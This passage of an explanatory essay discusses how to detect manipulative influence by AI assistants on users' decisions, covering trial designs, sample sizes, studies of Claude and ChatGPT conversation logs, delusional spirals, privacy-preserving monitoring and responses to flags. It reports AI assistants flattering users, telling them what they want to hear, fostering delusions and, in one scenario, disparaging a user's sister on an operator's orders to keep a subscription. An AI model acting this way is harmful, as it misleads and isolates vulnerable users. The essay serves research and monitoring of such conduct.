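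One group would then use the assistant under test and another a balanced version of it. The balanced version could start from the neutral assistant that Ibrahim and colleagues built, which wrote a reply without any instruction to agree or disagree, then removed leftover praise and validation in a second step. But removing praise wouldn't restore the missing reasons for Dana to stay, so the balanced version would also have to cover the main considerations on each side. For decisions this important, researchers shouldn't deliberately build an assistant worse than the one people already use. Velez and colleagues could argue covertly about basic income because a slightly different opinion on it did participants little harm.

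Comparing the groups' average opinions could miss the problem. If the assistant encouraged people to leave their jobs when they wanted to leave and to stay when they wanted to stay, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers should therefore measure how far each person moved towards the answer they had hoped to hear. If people moved equally far with both assistants, the cause was probably the evidence or having time to think. Any extra movement with the assistant under test would need another explanation.

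Half of each group, chosen at random, would also get free sessions with an independent adviser. If the difference between the two assistants shrank among these people, the adviser would probably have supplied something the assistant left out. All participants could still talk to friends and family, and the researchers would record how often participants did so and how the assistant responded when they mentioned it.

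The debriefing would have to explain the influence itself. Kirk and colleagues explained their research aims at the end of their study, and 93 percent of participants said they had enjoyed it, but people can enjoy a study without approving of how it influenced them. In this trial, participants would see how many arguments their assistant had given on each side and which important ones it had omitted. They would then say again which way they were leaning, and whether they would have agreed to this influence at the start. The debriefing should happen before they act on the decision, since the missing arguments would have been of little use to Dana after she resigned.

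A few months later, the researchers would ask what people had decided and whether they still approved. Much of the assistant's influence may have faded by then, so people would be judging it with views closer to their original ones. The trial would provide strong evidence of manipulation if the assistant moved people further towards what they hoped to hear than the balanced version did, an adviser or an explanation reversed much of that movement, and people objected once they understood it.

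### How many people it would take

Suppose that people's answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The formula used for the simulated series, with the same 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent significance level, then gives:

- For a 5-point difference: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 5)² = 392 people per group
- For a 1-point difference: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 1)² = 9,800 people per group

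An effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found would be about 0.85 points on this scale, and detecting it would take about 13,600 people per group.

Recording participants' views beforehand greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs. If their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces that number by 64 percent, to about 140 per group to detect a 5-point difference and 3,500 to detect a 1-point difference. If a fifth of participants drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the researchers have to recruit 25 percent more.

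Testing the independent adviser requires the most participants. To detect whether the adviser changes the assistant's effect by 5 points, the researchers have to compare two differences, the assistant's effect with the adviser and its effect without. If they don't use participants' earlier answers to reduce the sample size, they need 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 altogether.

A small average effect can still matter. An average of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in twenty moved by 20 points and nobody else moved. The second is plausible because the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only towards the few users who rewarded it. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine separately, such as people who are isolated or under financial pressure, and recruit enough people from each.

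A nine-month trial would probably be too slow to inform a decision about releasing a particular model, because the developer might have replaced the model before the results came in. An eight-week version could catch the larger effects before a major release. The full trial would be more useful for judging a training method, which a developer may use for several generations of models.

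## Monitoring conversations after release

After release, millions of people talk to a model every day, which gives its developer far more evidence about it than any trial could. But the conversations most likely to show harmful influence are often the ones people least want strangers to read.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might "disempower" its users, by which they mean any of three outcomes:

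- The person's beliefs about reality become less accurate.
- The person makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values.
- The person acts in ways that conflict with those values.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well they would suit other jobs, or lead them to put pay above the creative work they care about. It might also draft a cover letter that hides their real motives, and they might then send it.

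These outcomes overlap with manipulation but can occur without anyone hiding or intending anything. Anthropic stresses that users typically asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and that Claude complied rather than pushing them.

A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what they did after closing the app, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that in a doctor's relationship with a patient. A doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands an illness, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses that position.

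They also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. The table shows how often each severe rating occurred.

| What the rating measures | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for inauthentic value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
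| Potential for actions against one's values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user has no sense of self without Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence (amplifying factor) | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority (amplifying factor) | The user submits to Claude's wisdom completely | 1 in 3,900 |

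These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software (under 1 percent). It also became more common as each amplifying factor became more severe. However, the same model rated both the potential and the amplifying factors from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have received high ratings on everything.

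Distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel. The remark in version C that Dana's sister had never understood what she was capable of is such a claim, so this method might catch it.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

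Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, since people can regret a message they have sent but can't see that a belief is false while they still hold it. A developer that relies on thumbs-down ratings may therefore learn about the message a user regrets but not about Dana's one-sided picture in version B.

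### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. In a separate check, the researchers found that Haiku had discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

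The study also found that moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. People had also begun to discuss riskier subjects more often, but these ratings became more common within those subjects too.

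The cause of the trend is hard to identify from these data. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. Improvements in the models could also have produced the trend, because if fewer people complain about broken code, conversations about personal crises make up a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common.

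Privacy restrictions confined the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow one person from one conversation to the next. This is the most serious limitation for understanding long relationships. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to extract features from each conversation, group similar conversations and describe the groups without identifying anyone. This let them study patterns without reading people's conversations, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that private information can still leak from Clio's summaries.

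The instructions for rating distorted beliefs also say that a problem that appears less than once in 20 messages generally isn't a pattern, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. That rule is reasonable for one conversation, but in version B each conversation might deserve a rating of "none" or "mild", and nobody would combine the 200 ratings.

### Nineteen people with delusions

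*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The researchers advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and some participants had already appeared in news stories. They then excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The study can therefore describe what happened in severe cases, but not how common they are.

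Researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them to every message. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as hugely important, telling one person that an idea could become "multi-billion-dollar IP". Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

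Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, so we can't tell which of these behaviours are warning signs. A chatbot might also flatter a healthy novelist for months. The researchers say their labels can't be used to pick out delusional conversations, and they recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to check.

In the study's own checks, two researchers read all 133 messages the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. The model was also given only three earlier messages as context for each one it labelled. A tool that works this way could miss a change that takes months, even with someone's whole history available.

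### Why most flags can be wrong

When true cases are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a true case, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations:

- True cases flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Other conversations flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

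About 8 percent of the detector's flags are correct. Catching 99 percent of the true cases would raise that share to only 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent.

These accuracy figures are invented. Opus can't have wrongly given 1 percent of Claude conversations a severe rating for distorted beliefs, since it gave that rating to only 0.076 percent of them. But many of those ratings could still be wrong. The human check of 50 conversations deliberately included extra severe cases, so it doesn't show how often a severe rating is right in ordinary use.

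Counting flags across a whole relationship is more reliable than acting on a single flag. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a user with 200 harmless conversations has an 87 percent chance of at least one false flag, so a single flag is almost no evidence of a problem. The chance of eight or more false flags is only about one in 1,000. Suppose one user in 1,000 really has a problem, and it shows in 20 of their 200 conversations. The detector would flag about 18 of these, so nearly all such users would reach a threshold of eight. About half the users who reached it would then be true cases.

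This assumes that false alarms are independent, but often they won't be. Someone writing a thriller about a government plot could set off the detector every evening. Counting flags also works only if some individual conversations look bad. In version B, the detector might find nothing in any of the 200 conversations, and the developer would have to measure the trend across them.

### Seeing the whole relationship without exposing it

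Monitors could remove names and link each person's conversations together, but the remaining text can still reveal personal details. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated things such as their age, gender or religion. A language model then guessed each person's country, gender and age group from what was left. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

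The model also made systematic mistakes. It classified half the women as men, apparently because it associated technical subjects with men, and identified nobody over 44 correctly. So a supposedly anonymous history can expose some people and misrepresent others. Dana's history would be easy to recognise, since few teachers in one town are planning the same business and have the same disagreements with a sister.

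Companies already carry some information between conversations for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. Their narrow scope protects privacy, but it means they would contain nothing about Dana, who isn't in danger in any of the four versions.

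A summary could instead stay on the user's device. A small program there could count the reasons the assistant gave on each side of a decision and note how it responded when the user mentioned asking someone else. The developer would receive only totals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two techniques that would help. Federated logging analyzes the data on the device and sends out only the results. Local differential privacy adds random errors to the device's report, so that nobody can be sure what is true of any one person.

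For example, the developer might ask every device whether the assistant's advice had become sharply more one-sided. Each device tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and reports yes or no at random. If 30 percent of devices report yes, the developer can subtract the 25 percent that chance would produce and divide by the half that told the truth:

(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.10

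So advice has become one-sided for about 10 percent of users, but if Dana's phone answers yes, the chance that she is one of them is only one in four. This protection weakens if the device repeats the procedure every month, because the random errors average out. The developer also learns that there is a problem but not which users to help, so the device itself would have to tell Dana if she is affected.

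Users can also hold the records themselves. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to use this right and donate their ChatGPT histories. The histories covered an average of 714 days, far longer than any trial described so far. Over that time, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent.

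That figure is striking, but it is weak evidence of manipulation because the researchers counted a suggestion as followed whenever someone took up ChatGPT's closing question or gave the information it asked for. Answering "Which camera do you have?" would count. Still, the study shows that outsiders can study the same people for years without the company's help. Dana could review her own chat history in the same way, or give it to a careers adviser she trusts.

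A panel of volunteers would allow closer study, because researchers could also interview them and ask what they decided. But volunteers may behave differently if they know someone will read their conversations. Protecting their identities can also make it impossible for them to withdraw. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants could not have their histories deleted after donating them, because the researchers had kept no record of whose data was whose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people revise their permission as a study goes on. This requires such a record, preferably held by someone other than the researchers.

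Finally, the assistant's provider could show users a periodic review of the relationship. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do with each other. In Dana's case, a monthly review might show her that the share of reasons favouring resignation had risen from 55 to 85 percent, with links to the conversations so she could judge for herself. A separate program should write the review, because the assistant's own judgment of what is balanced may have drifted.

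| Method | Who sees the conversations | What it would reveal in Dana's case | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary on her device | Only Dana | The trend in B, and the discouraging remarks in C | The operator's reason for the remarks |
| Records she holds | Dana and anyone she chooses | The same, with the exact wording, and her original request in D | How her ratings shaped the advice in B |
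| Consenting panel | Researchers | Whether advice follows ratings among many people like her | Dana herself, unless she joins |
| Periodic review | Only Dana, if it runs on her device | The trend in B, while she can still ask for the other side | Anything the operator has removed, if it controls the review |

In version A, all four methods would show balanced advice. In version D, a simple count would look worse than in version B, so the summary and the review should record that Dana asked for one-sided arguments and when she last confirmed that request.

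The methods work best together. A review on Dana's device could help her before she resigns, and a panel could show the developer whether its training is causing the same drift in thousands of other people.

### What should follow a flag

Li and colleagues recommend distinguishing between what the system did, how the person's use of it changed, and what happened to the person. They also warn against treating automated labels as diagnoses. If a detector flags Dana's conversations, that is a reason to examine the assistant's advice, but it isn't evidence that she is dependent or deluded, or that she should stay in teaching.

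OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a procedure for a more urgent problem, the risk of self-harm. An adult user can nominate someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems at serious risk. When the automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained people review the situation before any message goes out. The message gives only the general reason for concern, with no details from the chat. Users can remove the contact at any time.

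Telling the user first and sharing very little would be sensible in Dana's case too. But it would not be sensible to notify her sister, because Dana is making a lawful decision about her own career and may have good reasons not to discuss it with her family yet.

The first response to a flag should do little harm if the flag is wrong. The next time Dana raises the subject, the assistant could give her the best reasons for staying, and the review could show her how the balance had changed. A person should read her conversations only if she agrees or someone may be in immediate danger.

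The developer can often investigate without reading the conversations. If many of one operator's customers stop mentioning other people, the developer can read the operator's instructions, which contain nothing private about Dana. In version C, those instructions would be enough to suspend the operator. The developer should also make sure the operator's customers learn what the instructions were, because Dana can't reconsider those remarks about her sister unless she knows they served to protect a subscription.

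Version B has no operator to suspend. The developer should rerun the matched tests from before release and correct the training if the advice follows users' preferences. It should also tell the people whose advice was skewed, because they may act on it, for example by resigning, before a better model is available.

Developers should record and publish how many flags turn out to be correct. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged histories from people who have agreed to it. If they investigate only flagged conversations, they will find the detector's false alarms but not the cases it misses.
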